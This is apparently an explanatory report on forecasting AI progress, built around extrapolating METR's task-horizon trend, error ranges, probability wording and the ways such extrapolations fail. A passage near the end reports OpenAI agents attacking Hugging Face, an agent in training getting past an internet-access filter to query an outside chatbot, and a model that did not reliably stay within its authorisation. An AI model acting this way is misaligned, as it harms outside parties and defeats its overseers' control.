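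A forecaster has to defend the choice of window, and the evidence is mixed. Malo and colleagues tested the longer view by fitting a line only to leading models released before February 2025, when coding agents arrived, and comparing it with later ones. All eight later models beat the line, and the median model had a horizon 3.6 times as long as predicted, so forecasts based on the older data would have been badly late. But the test was run after the acceleration, so it shows that progress sped up in 2025, and a forecaster still has to judge whether the faster rate will last.

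Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give a reason for caution about the recent windows. They re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range in 2024 and early 2025, so some of the growth behind the 89-day and 131-day figures took relatively little improvement in ability.

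Their analysis doesn't overturn the trend. When they plotted each model's estimated ability instead of its horizon and rescaled the result, it almost matched METR's chart. But they point out that nobody knows how difficulty rises with length for tasks longer than those in the current suite, the longest of which take about 30 hours. The whole second half of the climb to 160 hours is beyond that length.

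A different method gives an even later date. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates how long tasks take people from the performance of AI models, without timing anybody on the new tasks. It finds that the length of tasks models can complete doubles about every six months, and puts the best model at the time at roughly two hours. At that rate, 160 hours is 6.3 doublings, or more than three years, away. The two methods' scales are not interchangeable, which is another reason to name the source in the claim.

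The forecast depends on the starting point as well as the slope. The table starts from Opus 4.6, which was well above the trend when it came out. Malo and colleagues start from their fitted line, which reaches 12 hours only around May 2026. With almost the same doubling time as METR's 131 days, they forecast a time horizon of one working month in September 2027, three months later than the table. Their fit to the data since 2019 gives November 2028. The choice of starting point depends on whether the latest model's lead over the trend will persist or fade, which also determines how uncertain the forecast should be.

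### Working out the error

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the quantity, μ is the average change per step (the drift), and n is a random surprise. In a random walk every surprise is permanent, so an unusually strong AI model raises all later forecasts, and errors accumulate as the forecast reaches further ahead. A conventional fitted line treats surprises as temporary, so its forecast for next year is back on the line.

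Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from the last m changes and predicts τ steps ahead. The variance of the forecast error, which is its average squared size, is roughly

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of one surprise. The first part, K²τ, comes from the τ surprises still to come. The second comes from getting the drift slightly wrong. An estimate from m changes has a variance of K²/m, and an error in the slope grows in proportion to the distance, so its square grows with τ². With five past changes and a forecast ten steps ahead, the bracket is 10 + 20 = 30, and most of the error comes from the badly estimated drift. With 33 past changes it is only 13.

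The forecaster also has to estimate K. Farmer and Lafond show that this multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which doubles it when m is 5 and adds 7% when m is 33. Estimating K also changes the bell curve to a Student t distribution, which has fatter tails.

They then tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date when the later outcomes are already known. They started with 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. The test produced more than 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each using only the five yearly changes before its starting date.

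The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, apparently because surprises in one year tend to continue into the next. The model fitted well once it included this correlation, with a strength of 0.63. Forecasts also improved as m rose, up to 16, the longest window that could be properly tested. Over long distances, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

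These results come from yearly cost data, not AI test scores. The study also makes the method look better than it is, because it selected the 53 improving technologies using each full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. It left out 13 others, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. For AI, the safest use of the study is as a warning that a simple error calculation probably gives too narrow a range.

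The same calculation can be done by hand for the task horizon. In February 2025 the longest was 60 minutes. At three-month intervals after that it was 121, 214, 320 and 720 minutes. The gains were 1.01, 0.82, 0.58 and 1.17 doublings, an average of 0.90 a quarter with a K of 0.25. By February 2027, four quarters after Opus 4.6, the forecast is 3.58 more doublings, or 144 hours. Doubling the variance, as the hindcasts suggest, gives

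2 × 0.25² × (4 + 4²/4) ≈ 1.0

The typical error is therefore about one doubling. An 80% prediction interval, the range that should contain the true value four times in five, runs from about 45 to 460 hours. The probability of a horizon of at least 160 hours by February 2027 is the share of the distribution above that threshold, which is about 45% because 160 hours is just above the median. Repeating this for each date produces a curve of probabilities.

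Four changes are a small sample, and the year they cover was unusually smooth. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster also had larger surprises, typically about three-quarters as big as the yearly improvement. For the task horizon in that year, the ratio was about a seventh. METR's figures going back to GPT-4 in March 2023 give a slower drift, 0.66 doublings a quarter, and a K three times as large, because the horizon hardly moved in 2023 and then rose twelvefold between May 2024 and February 2025. The table shows both calculations as a forecaster could have made them in February 2026.

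| 160 hours by the end of | From one year of data | From three years of data | Weighted 70:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| February 2027 | 45% | 34% | 42% |
| August 2027 | 84% | 53% | 75% |
| February 2028 | 93% | 65% | 85% |
| February 2029 | 97% | 77% | 91% |

The longer record gives the higher probability in August 2026 and the lower one afterwards, because larger surprises make both a very early and a very late crossing more likely. The weights are an analyst's judgement, in this case that recent growth is more informative. Anyone who follows Farmer and Lafond's advice to use the longest window would reverse them. (Strictly, these are chances that the horizon is above 160 hours on the date. The record can't fall, so the chance of having passed 160 hours at some time before then is a little higher.)

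These ranges are wide, but they account for more of the uncertainty than many published ones do. Malo and colleagues give April 2027 to February 2028 as their range for a working month. They explain that it reflects uncertainty from which models happen to be in the sample, but not from METR's choice of tasks. It also doesn't account for future surprises.

New measurements should change the forecast. The one-year record predicted about 44 hours by early September 2026, and the three-year record about 31. GPT-6 Astra was released that month, and press reports of METR's November assessment put it at about a working week, or 40 hours. Going from 40 to 160 hours takes two doublings, which puts the crossing in late March 2027 at the faster drift and in early June at the slower one. The probability for February 2028 rises from 93% to about 95% on the one-year record and from 65% to about 72% on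 the three-year record. METR's tasks had changed in the meantime, though, so a careful forecaster would treat the 40 hours as provisional until METR's own figure and interval were available.

### Adjusting for limits and decisions

A trend curve is based only on past data, so an analyst who knows something specific about the future may have reason to adjust the forecast. But the forecast may already account for some of the same risks. The errors Farmer and Lafond measured, for example, include the effects of breaks in technology trends. An analyst who widens the forecast to match those errors, and then takes another 20 points off the probability because "trends sometimes break", has counted that possibility twice. An adjustment needs a named cause, an approximate date, and a reason why past data don't already reflect it.

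Limits on inputs can be a good reason to give some weight to the slower rate. Hobbs and colleagues expected the rapid growth in compute used to train models to reason to slow by 2026, when it would approach the total training compute available. So far this is not a reason to drop the faster rate, since press reports of METR's November assessment still put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

Planned decisions can qualify too. If a company has announced when its next large data centre will open, or a regulator has set the date when a licence becomes necessary, the analyst knows roughly when the conditions behind the curve will change. For a claim about METR's figures, METR's own decision matters most. It has said that it must build longer tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian think that extending the suite beyond about 30 hours will be difficult.

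Suppose an analyst thinks that, if a model can do 160-hour tasks, the chance that METR will have measured and published this is 60% by August 2027, 70% by February 2028 and 80% by February 2029. Multiplying by the last column of the table gives the probability of the claim as written:

- August 2027: 75% × 60% = 45%
- February 2028: 85% × 70% ≈ 60%
- February 2029: 91% × 80% ≈ 73%

The measurement problem lowers the probability for February 2028 by 25 points. The 85% figure is more relevant to a reader who cares about what AI can do rather than what METR publishes, and a good entry would report both probabilities.

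A typical mistake at this stage is to judge each date separately. For example, an analyst might put METR's chance of publishing at 75% for August 2027 and, a week later, at 60% for February 2028, and end up with overall probabilities of 56% and 51%. The later date's overall probability can't be lower, because anything that has happened by August 2027 has also happened by February 2028. Similarly, a horizon of 160 hours can't be more probable than one of 80 hours by the same date. Writing all the dates and thresholds in one table makes such errors easy to spot.

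Some developments have no trend to extend because AI's score has always been near zero. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) that extrapolation works well for the pace of progress on tasks AI can already do to some extent, but badly for tasks it can't do at all. For human-level AI, he reasons from the human brain instead. Evolution found the brain's learning algorithm using at most about 10^45 operations. Humanity's total so far is perhaps 10^30 at the upper end, which leaves a gap of 15 factors of ten. If the computation needed to find an equally good algorithm is equally likely to fall in any of those 15 factors, and humanity's total grows a thousandfold by 2030, there is a 3 in 15, or 20%, chance of finding one by then. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for doubts about the model, but thinks the true probability of human-level AI by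 2030 is higher.

This probability depends heavily on the assumption that every factor of ten is equally likely to contain the answer, and nobody has evidence for that. It is still a dated probability with visible steps, so a critic can change one assumption and see how the result changes. It deserves a much lower confidence rating than a forecast from a measured series.

### Putting the probability into words

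Many readers never see the percentage, because reports turn it into words. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office for national intelligence estimates, described the resulting confusion in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A 1951 estimate had called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent meant a probability of about 65%, but a State Department official had understood something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

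Kent proposed fixed meanings for a few phrases, and several institutions have since adopted their own scales. US intelligence agencies use the scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203. British analysts use a "probability yardstick" from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the official responsible for standards in the field. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a third scale in its reports.

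| Kent (1964) | US directive ICD 203 | UK yardstick (PHIA) | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95–100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |
| – | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40–50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
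| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| – | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: 0–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |

The scales use different words for the same probability, even in ordinary cases. The claim about METR's figure, at 60%, is "likely" on the American and British scales, but the IPCC reserves that word for 66% and above. At 85%, the claim would be "very likely" on the American scale and only "likely" on the IPCC's. The British scale has gaps between its bands, which discourage arguments about whether something is 76% or 74% but leave no word for a forecaster whose estimate is 77%. The IPCC's bands overlap, so "likely" covers everything from 66% to certainty, and an author may use it for a 95% chance.

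Publishing a scale doesn't ensure that readers use it. In an experiment that the CIA's Richards Heuer described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports assigned percentages to sentences that differed only in the probability phrase. They agreed on "better than even" and differed widely on most of the rest. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave volunteers sentences from IPCC reports. The volunteers read phrases such as "very likely" and "very unlikely" as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range inside the sentence helped more than providing the official conversion table.

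The easy remedy is to write the number first and then add the word, with the name of its scale, for readers who want one, as in "60% (likely, on the ICD 203 scale)". A rater who starts with the word loses information, because "likely" on that scale covers both 56% and 79%. Those two probabilities would lead to opposite choices in a decision with a break-even point of 70%.

ICD 203 forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in one sentence. "We assess with high confidence that a crossing is likely" leaves many readers unsure whether the analysts are describing the event or the evidence. For the worked claim, an analyst could write: "There is a 60% chance that METR will have published a horizon of at least 160 hours by 29 February 2028. We have low confidence in this figure because it depends partly on a guess about METR's future tasks."

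### Combining several raters

When several people rate the same claim, their combined estimate is usually more accurate than a typical member's, because some of their errors cancel. This requires them to write down their numbers before they talk, as in a Delphi survey, and to use the same resolution criterion.

Suppose five raters give the claim 20%, 45%, 55%, 65% and 95%. The mean is 56% and the median, the middle answer, is 55%. A third method is to convert each probability to odds, so that 20% becomes 0.25 and 95% becomes 19, take the geometric mean, and convert back, which gives 61%. The three methods give similar results unless a rater is extremely sure. If the fifth rater says 99.9% instead of 95%, the mean rises to 57% and the median stays at 55%, but the geometric mean of the odds now gives 77%.

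The jump is sensible if the fifth rater knows something the others don't, such as an unpublished result. If she just tends to give extreme probabilities like 99.9%, the median limits her effect on the group's estimate. For a small panel without a record of past accuracy, the median is the safer default. Because "2027" and "never" can't be averaged, each rater should give probabilities for the same list of dates, and the group should combine them date by date. If every rater's own probabilities rise with time, the combined ones will too.

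A harder problem is how much the raters' evidence overlaps. Suppose two people would both have said 50% before doing any research, and each finds one piece of evidence and moves to 70%, which is odds of 7 to 3. If the two pieces are independent, someone who had both would multiply the odds, reach 49 to 9, and say 84%, so the average of 70% is too low. But if both moved because they had read the same METR chart, 70% is correct, and raising it would count the chart twice. Most people who rate AI agents have read that chart. A group should list its members' main evidence before giving much weight to their agreement.

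Raters can also reach the same probability while disagreeing about its components. One may think a 160-hour model is 90% likely and give METR a 50% chance of measuring it if it exists, while another may put those figures at 50% and 90%. Both arrive at 45% for the published claim, but news of a powerful new model would change their forecasts by different amounts. Asking raters for the components as well as the final figure reveals the disagreement and shows what the group should investigate next, in this case how quickly AI is improving and whether METR can build longer tasks.

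## Where do extrapolations of AI trends go wrong?

The forecast of a 160-hour task horizon assumed that growth would continue at one of two past rates, with random variation. Extrapolations can also fail for reasons that no error formula covers, such as when an analyst picks the wrong type of curve, trusts a score that no longer tracks ability, or overlooks that a company could stop training. Several of the cases below involve METR's data, because different people have extrapolated the same figures to very different dates.

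### The shape of the curve

METR's original paper fitted an exponential curve to its task horizons. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) instead fitted a sigmoid, or S-curve, to the 15 models METR had counted as leading the field, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. A sigmoid grows almost exponentially at first, reaches a turning point at half its final height, and then flattens. The fitted curve passed its turning point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published. The paper reports a mean squared error (the average of the squared gaps between curve and data) of 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes.

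The result depends on measuring the gaps in minutes. Suppose one model has a horizon of 4 minutes and a later one a horizon of 160 minutes, and two invented curves try to match them:

| | First model (4 minutes) | Second model (160 minutes) | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve A | 8 | 160 | 16 | 1.0 |
| Curve B | 4 | 128 | 1,024 | 0.1 |

Curve A fits much better than curve B when errors are measured in minutes, but much worse when they are measured in doublings. Early models have horizons of only a few seconds, so a curve's errors on them are small in minutes, and the squared error depends almost entirely on the last few models. In doublings, a miss by a factor of two counts the same in 2019 as in 2025.

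The logarithmic scale suits these data better because the measurement errors grow in proportion to the horizon. METR's confidence intervals for the models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 all span a factor of roughly three to four, whether the horizon is a few minutes or several hours.

METR fitted its exponential curve in logarithms. Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid in minutes and scored both curves in minutes, which favours the sigmoid. The sigmoid also has an advantage because it has three adjustable parameters and the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both advantages, call the comparison unfair, and note that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them. They offer the sigmoid as a plausible alternative, not a refutation. A later conference version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, has a more confident title, but according to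 its abstract it still aims to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make a rigorous one.

The sigmoid had the smallest error in the paper's comparison, but within a few months newer models had made it the worst forecast. A sigmoid's turning point is at half its height, and GPT-5, released two months after the turning point, had a horizon of 138 minutes on the tasks the team used. The curve's ceiling therefore can't be far above 276 minutes, or about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the month of the preprint, had a horizon of about 12 hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, which alone had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but raising the ceiling by the same proportion only takes it to about seven hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts at five hours, so that result alone doesn't rule out the higher ceiling. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview, tested in the spring,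 starts at 8.5 hours, which is above it.

The paper also has a more interesting model, in which a system's ability is the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning that post-training adds. Each follows its own S-curve. In the paper's fit, base models passed their turning point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Multiplying S-curves can produce growth that looks exponential for years. Suppose three technologies each double a system's ability every year, so that it grows eightfold. As they flatten one by one, growth falls to fourfold, then to twofold, and then stops, unless somebody invents a new technology in the meantime. Anyone who extends METR's line is therefore assuming that new technologies will keep arriving in time.

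This model and METR's exponential gave similar forecasts until about July 2026, after which the two-technology curve flattened. Both forecasts were too low. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 138 minutes gives just under seven hours by July, or about ten after allowing for the new tasks, but Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. Press accounts of METR's November assessment don't describe a plateau either. This doesn't refute the general point about needing new technologies, because a plateau could still come later.

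Past data are a poor guide to which curve a trend will follow. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical re-analysis posted online, found that four curves fit METR's results about equally well: an exponential, two that can accelerate, and one that levels off. The exponential and the faster of the accelerating curves reached one-month tasks ten months apart and 125-year tasks 31 months apart, while the curve that levels off almost never reached either.

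A little algebra shows why a ceiling is so hard to see in advance. A sigmoid's growth rate at any moment is

growth rate = r × (1 − h/C)

where r is the early growth rate, h the current level and C the ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth has slowed by only 10%, which would lengthen a doubling time of 131 days to 146. METR's interval for that doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, so nobody could distinguish the slowdown from noise. At a fifth of the ceiling the doubling time is 164 days, just outside the interval, but by then the ceiling is little more than two doublings away. A good exponential fit can't rule out a plateau three doublings ahead.

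### Models with too many adjustable numbers

Forecasters who suspect that growth will speed up or slow down can build that into a model, but each addition needs a number that the data may not supply. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, came with a model to predict the arrival of the first "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can, much faster and more cheaply. One of the model's two methods extrapolated the trend in METR's task horizon. In June 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published a detailed critique of the model.

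One of the model's main curves made each doubling of the horizon 10% shorter than the one before. If the first takes T months, the time needed for all the doublings together, including the first, is

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

With T at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the start of 2029. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula, so an AI that could manage only a few nanoseconds of work in 2025 would reach infinity on the same day as one that could manage 15 minutes. But changing the 10% to 5% doubles the sum to 20T, or 90 months, which moves the date to late 2032. The forecasters had almost no data for choosing between 10% and 5%, yet the original model included no uncertainty in the figure.

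To show how little the data constrain such extrapolations, titotal drew six curves, each with a plausible argument for which past results to count. On these curves, a superhuman coder arrives between less than a year and ten years from now, or never.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data, accepted several corrections and paid titotal $500. Fixing the mistakes titotal identified moved their median date by about nine months. Those fixes, together with corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and small changes of the forecasters' own, moved the median in one forecaster's version from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

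They stood by the accelerating curve and now think they should have given it more than its original 45% weight. They argue that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite horizon, which only faster-than-exponential growth can reach in a finite amount of progress. They also expect long tasks to depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI able to do 1,000-year tasks could nearly do 2,000-year ones.

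The first argument has a gap, because METR doesn't score models relative to people. An AI could outperform every human on ten-year projects and still fail more than half of them, so its horizon would be below ten years. The second argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or whether each doubling should take 10% less time than the last.

In an especially useful test, titotal ran the model backwards and found that its reconstruction of past years matched neither METR's earlier results nor the forecasters' own view of how much AI had sped up research. In their response, the forecasters attribute most of the mismatch to a bug. With the bug fixed, the accelerating curve fits the past much better and the exponential fits it worse, but the forecasters admit that they hadn't run this test before publishing and that the good fit was luck.

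Their defence of modelling in general is stronger. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about how soon AI will change legal work, and ignoring the question amounts to assuming that it won't happen soon. They also point out that large corrections are common. Correcting some key estimates in an earlier model by Tom Davidson would move its median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. That is a good reason to publish a model so that others can find its errors, and also a reason to give low confidence to any date from a model that outsiders haven't yet checked.

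### Scores that stop measuring

Some extrapolations fail because they extend the wrong quantity. If a model's benchmark score rises from 40% to 60% to 80% at half-year intervals, a straight line gives 100% next and then an impossible 120%. Extending the odds of a correct answer avoids this. The odds rise from 0.67 to 1.5 to 4, growing by a factor of about 2.4 each time, so the next two scores would be about 91% and 96%.

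Extrapolating along an S-curve only works if the forecaster knows the ceiling. One of AI 2027's methods started from RE-Bench, a METR set of machine-learning research tasks that take an expert about eight hours each. Scores are relative to human performance and have no obvious maximum. When titotal fitted an ordinary S-curve, it showed that AI models had nearly reached their ceiling. The forecasters had instead assumed a ceiling of 2.0, well above the 1.5 that they thought the best human would score. They reported that changing the ceiling to 1.75 or 2.25 made little difference, but this test left out ceilings below 1.5, which would have meant that AI never reached the best human's score.

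A fitted figure can also disagree with the results behind it. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours, yet METR gave it a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The model solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and those failures pulled the whole curve down. The post argues against drawing large conclusions from a part of the scale with only 14 tasks.

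Errors in a trend's slope grow as the trend is extrapolated, unlike errors in its level. The re-analysis of METR's data estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but 0.8 minutes for a random task of that length. People who work with METR questioned the lower figure in the comments, and one suggested that noisy estimates of task length explained part of it. The 26-fold difference is 4.7 doublings, which delays every later date by the same amount, about 20 months at that analysis's 4.3 months per doubling. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that capping task lengths at eight hours lowers recent 50% horizons by only 10–15%. But the cap mostly affects the newest models, so it changes the slope as well as the level, and its effect grows with every year of extrapolation.

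Agreement among several indicators can also create false confidence. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tests for a speed-up using METR's horizons and a mathematics index that combines results from FrontierMath and three other sources. FrontierMath also feeds the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so the mathematics index and the ECI partly measure the same thing. METR's tasks are separate, but all three indicators cover largely the same models. They may also share a bias, because reasoning models and many new tests of multi-step reasoning both arrived around 2024. Part of the speed-up since then may come from testing the new models on what they do best.

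When the errors of n indicators have an average correlation of ρ, the indicators are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Three indicators with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 1.15. A forecaster who counts them as three confirmations will state far too much confidence.

### Ability and effect

An accurate forecast of AI ability can still lead to a wrong forecast of its effects. Suppose writing code takes 30 of every 100 hours in a software project. An AI that makes coding ten times faster cuts the project to 73 hours, a speed-up of 1.37. One that makes it a hundred times faster cuts the project to 70.3 hours, a speed-up of 1.42. The second AI raises output by only 4% more than the first because the other 70 hours go on work that neither speeds up. This could explain the randomised trial cited by Hobbs and colleagues, in which expert engineers were no faster with AI assistants.

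The opposite mistake is to assume that AI will never do the other 70 hours. Erdil finds this mistake in the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models could affect about 20% of US tasks, measured by wages, and automation would be worth the cost for 23% of those. That leaves 4.6% of tasks, and a saving of around 15% on each gives a gain of about 0.8%. Erdil considers this reasonable for a better version of 2024's language models, but not for whatever AI exists in 2034. If AI could affect 40% of tasks, automation paid off for 60% of those, and the saving were 30%, the same formula would give 10%. These higher inputs are invented, but they show how much the result depends on keeping all three at their 2024 values.

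### Limits that gave way and limits that held

People who forecast a slowdown usually expect some resource to run out. High-quality text was forecast to run out around 2024, but developers learned to filter web text and train on it repeatedly. Ge and colleagues say that the cost of scaling stopped base models from improving exponentially, and that reasoning then took over as the source of improvement.

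The Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects similar cases from other fields. The United Nations has repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, but they have kept falling. Year after year, forecasters expected solar installations to stop growing, but they kept growing. The post's leading example is the Ge paper. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, also helped write AI 2027, so he has a stake in the argument.

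He also describes a trend that did reach a limit. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, from propellers to jets to ramjets, which reached about 3,500 km/h. No government or company wanted to pay for anything faster, so the record still stands. A good engineer could have predicted the maximum speed of a ramjet, and a good economist could have predicted that nobody would fund its successor.

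For AI, the same test means asking how close an input is to running out, what could replace it, and whether anyone would pay for the replacement. Developers had several substitutes for new text and plenty of money to try them. Advanced chips are harder to replace because a new factory takes years to build.

A limit may also end one trend without ending another. The hundredfold increase in training compute between GPT models ended with GPT-5, so a forecast that extrapolated it would have failed. METR's task horizon kept growing, however, because more post-training provided some of the improvement.

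### Decisions that no curve contained

OpenAI interrupted its own progress several times in 2026. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, it put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning (training by rewards) aimed at deployment (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Its largest planned training run of this type stayed on hold until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). On 20 September an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

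Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). A trend line through METR's results up to June 2026 could not have predicted this, because those results all predate OpenAI's pauses.

The effect on the trend was smaller than the headlines might suggest. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, so the public waited at most about two months longer for a new model, or about half a doubling at 110 days per doubling. METR's trend line also follows the best model from any company, so a pause at one developer matters less if its rivals keep going. A pause is more likely to falsify a claim about publicly released models, such as the 160-hour one, than a claim about models inside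 a laboratory. GPT-6.1 Astra could not have made the 160-hour claim true, however long its task horizon, unless OpenAI released it.

A forecaster can allow for such pauses without double-counting, because the errors measured on earlier data don't include them. Suppose there is a 20% chance each quarter of a pause that delays the leading public model by two months. Over six quarters, the expected delay is 6 × 0.2 × 2, or 2.4 months. A legal ban on large training runs would be less likely and last longer, so averaging it into the same figure would hide it. The forecaster should give a ban its own probability and state how it would affect the claim.

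### Task difficulty or straight lines?

Erdil thinks a more basic problem than choosing the wrong curve is that people who start from what AI can do today tend to imagine the same AI, only better. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers would do best where a programmer could write down rules for every contingency. Machine learning then made such rules unnecessary for many tasks. Later in the decade, economists described AI as "prediction machines", which fit the systems of the time but didn't fit later ones that write text and code. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do leaves out programming and mathematics.

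Erdil would start from how hard a task is, as he does in his brain-based estimate for human-level AI. He calculates that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, or about 10^24 in the first 30 years of life, and that people learn from a limited amount of data. AI developers already have that much computing power and, for most tasks, that much data, but they lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution had far longer to perfect movement and perception than scientific reasoning, so human algorithms for science are probably easier to beat than those for movement and perception. Erdil therefore expects AI to automate scientific work earlier than studies based on the abilities of current language models suggest.

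The case for straight lines is that experts who predicted a bend have often been wrong about when it would come. Alexander argues that anyone who expects AI progress to slow should either model its causes, such as data centre construction and better algorithms, or fall back on Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If it has lasted a years, the chance that it ends within the next b years is

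b / (a + b)

A simple rule estimates the chance that a trend will end soon from how long it has already lasted. Counting from 2019, AI's rapid progress has lasted seven years, so the chance that it ends within two more is 2/(7+2), or 22%. The estimate depends on the start date. METR's faster doubling times apply only from 2024, and a two-year-old trend has a 2/(2+2), or 50%, chance of changing within two years. The rule therefore gives much more reason to expect AI to keep improving than to expect the latest doubling time to hold. It also doesn't predict whether growth would speed up or slow down.

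The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Frey and Osborne were guessing which new tasks AI would learn, not extending a measured series, and Erdil distrusts extrapolation mainly for new tasks. He has one example that is closer to extending a fitted line, though it relies on experts' impressions rather than measurements. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their fields had come towards human-level ability in 20 years, and extending their answers put human-level AI a century or more away.

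Both writers also chose their examples to make a point. A list of failed predictions of slowdown can't show how often slowdowns happen when predicted, and Erdil doesn't count the extrapolations that succeeded. For a task horizon or a price, a fitted line with a wide range is the better starting point. For a task on which AI scores almost zero, a low-confidence forecast based on the task's difficulty is better, because a straight line through two scores near zero can put success centuries away.

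### Tests to run before trusting an extrapolation

| Test | How to run it | When to lower confidence or rewrite the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Other shapes | Fit an S-curve and an accelerating curve to the same data | Their dates fall outside the range you planned to publish |
| Two scales | Compare the curves' errors in ordinary units and in logarithms | A different curve wins on each scale |
| Hindcast | Remove the last year of data, refit, and forecast that year | The results fall outside the forecast range |
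| Judgement calls | List every number that somebody chose without data, then halve and double each one | One of them moves the date by more than a year |
| Absurd start | Enter a starting value far too low to be true | The forecast date hardly changes |
| Ceiling | Find the highest possible score, allowing for faulty questions, and try ceilings below your threshold | The forecast needs a score near or above the ceiling |
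| Overlap | List the benchmarks and AI models behind each indicator | Most of them appear in more than one indicator |
| Effect | Name what has to happen between the ability and its consequence, and find data on that | You have data only on the ability |
| Limits | For each input, estimate when it runs out, what could replace it and who would pay | It runs out before your date and has no funded substitute |
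| Decisions | List who could stop or delay the trend, and any dates they have announced | One person or company could make the claim false |
| New tasks | Check whether AI already succeeds on some of the tasks in the claim | Its score is close to zero, so there is no trend to extend |

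## How should impact be rated and combined with probability?

A planner who knows that a claim has a 60% chance of coming true still has to decide how much it matters. Without a definition, an impact rating of "high" is as vague as "likely", because one rater may mean a few hundred lost jobs and another a national emergency. Tying each level to something people can count solves this problem.

### An impact scale with observable levels

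The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) covers 89 emergencies, from pandemics to a ship blocking a major port. For each one, the responsible department describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst plausible version once officials have ruled out highly unlikely variations. The department estimates the chance of that scenario within five years, or two years for deliberate attacks. It then scores the harm from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. The published examples include these:

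| | 1 Minor | 2 Limited | 3 Moderate | 4 Significant | 5 Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1–8 | 9–40 | 41–200 | 201–1,000 | Over 1,000 |
| Economic cost | Millions of pounds | Tens of millions | Hundreds of millions | Billions | Tens of billions |

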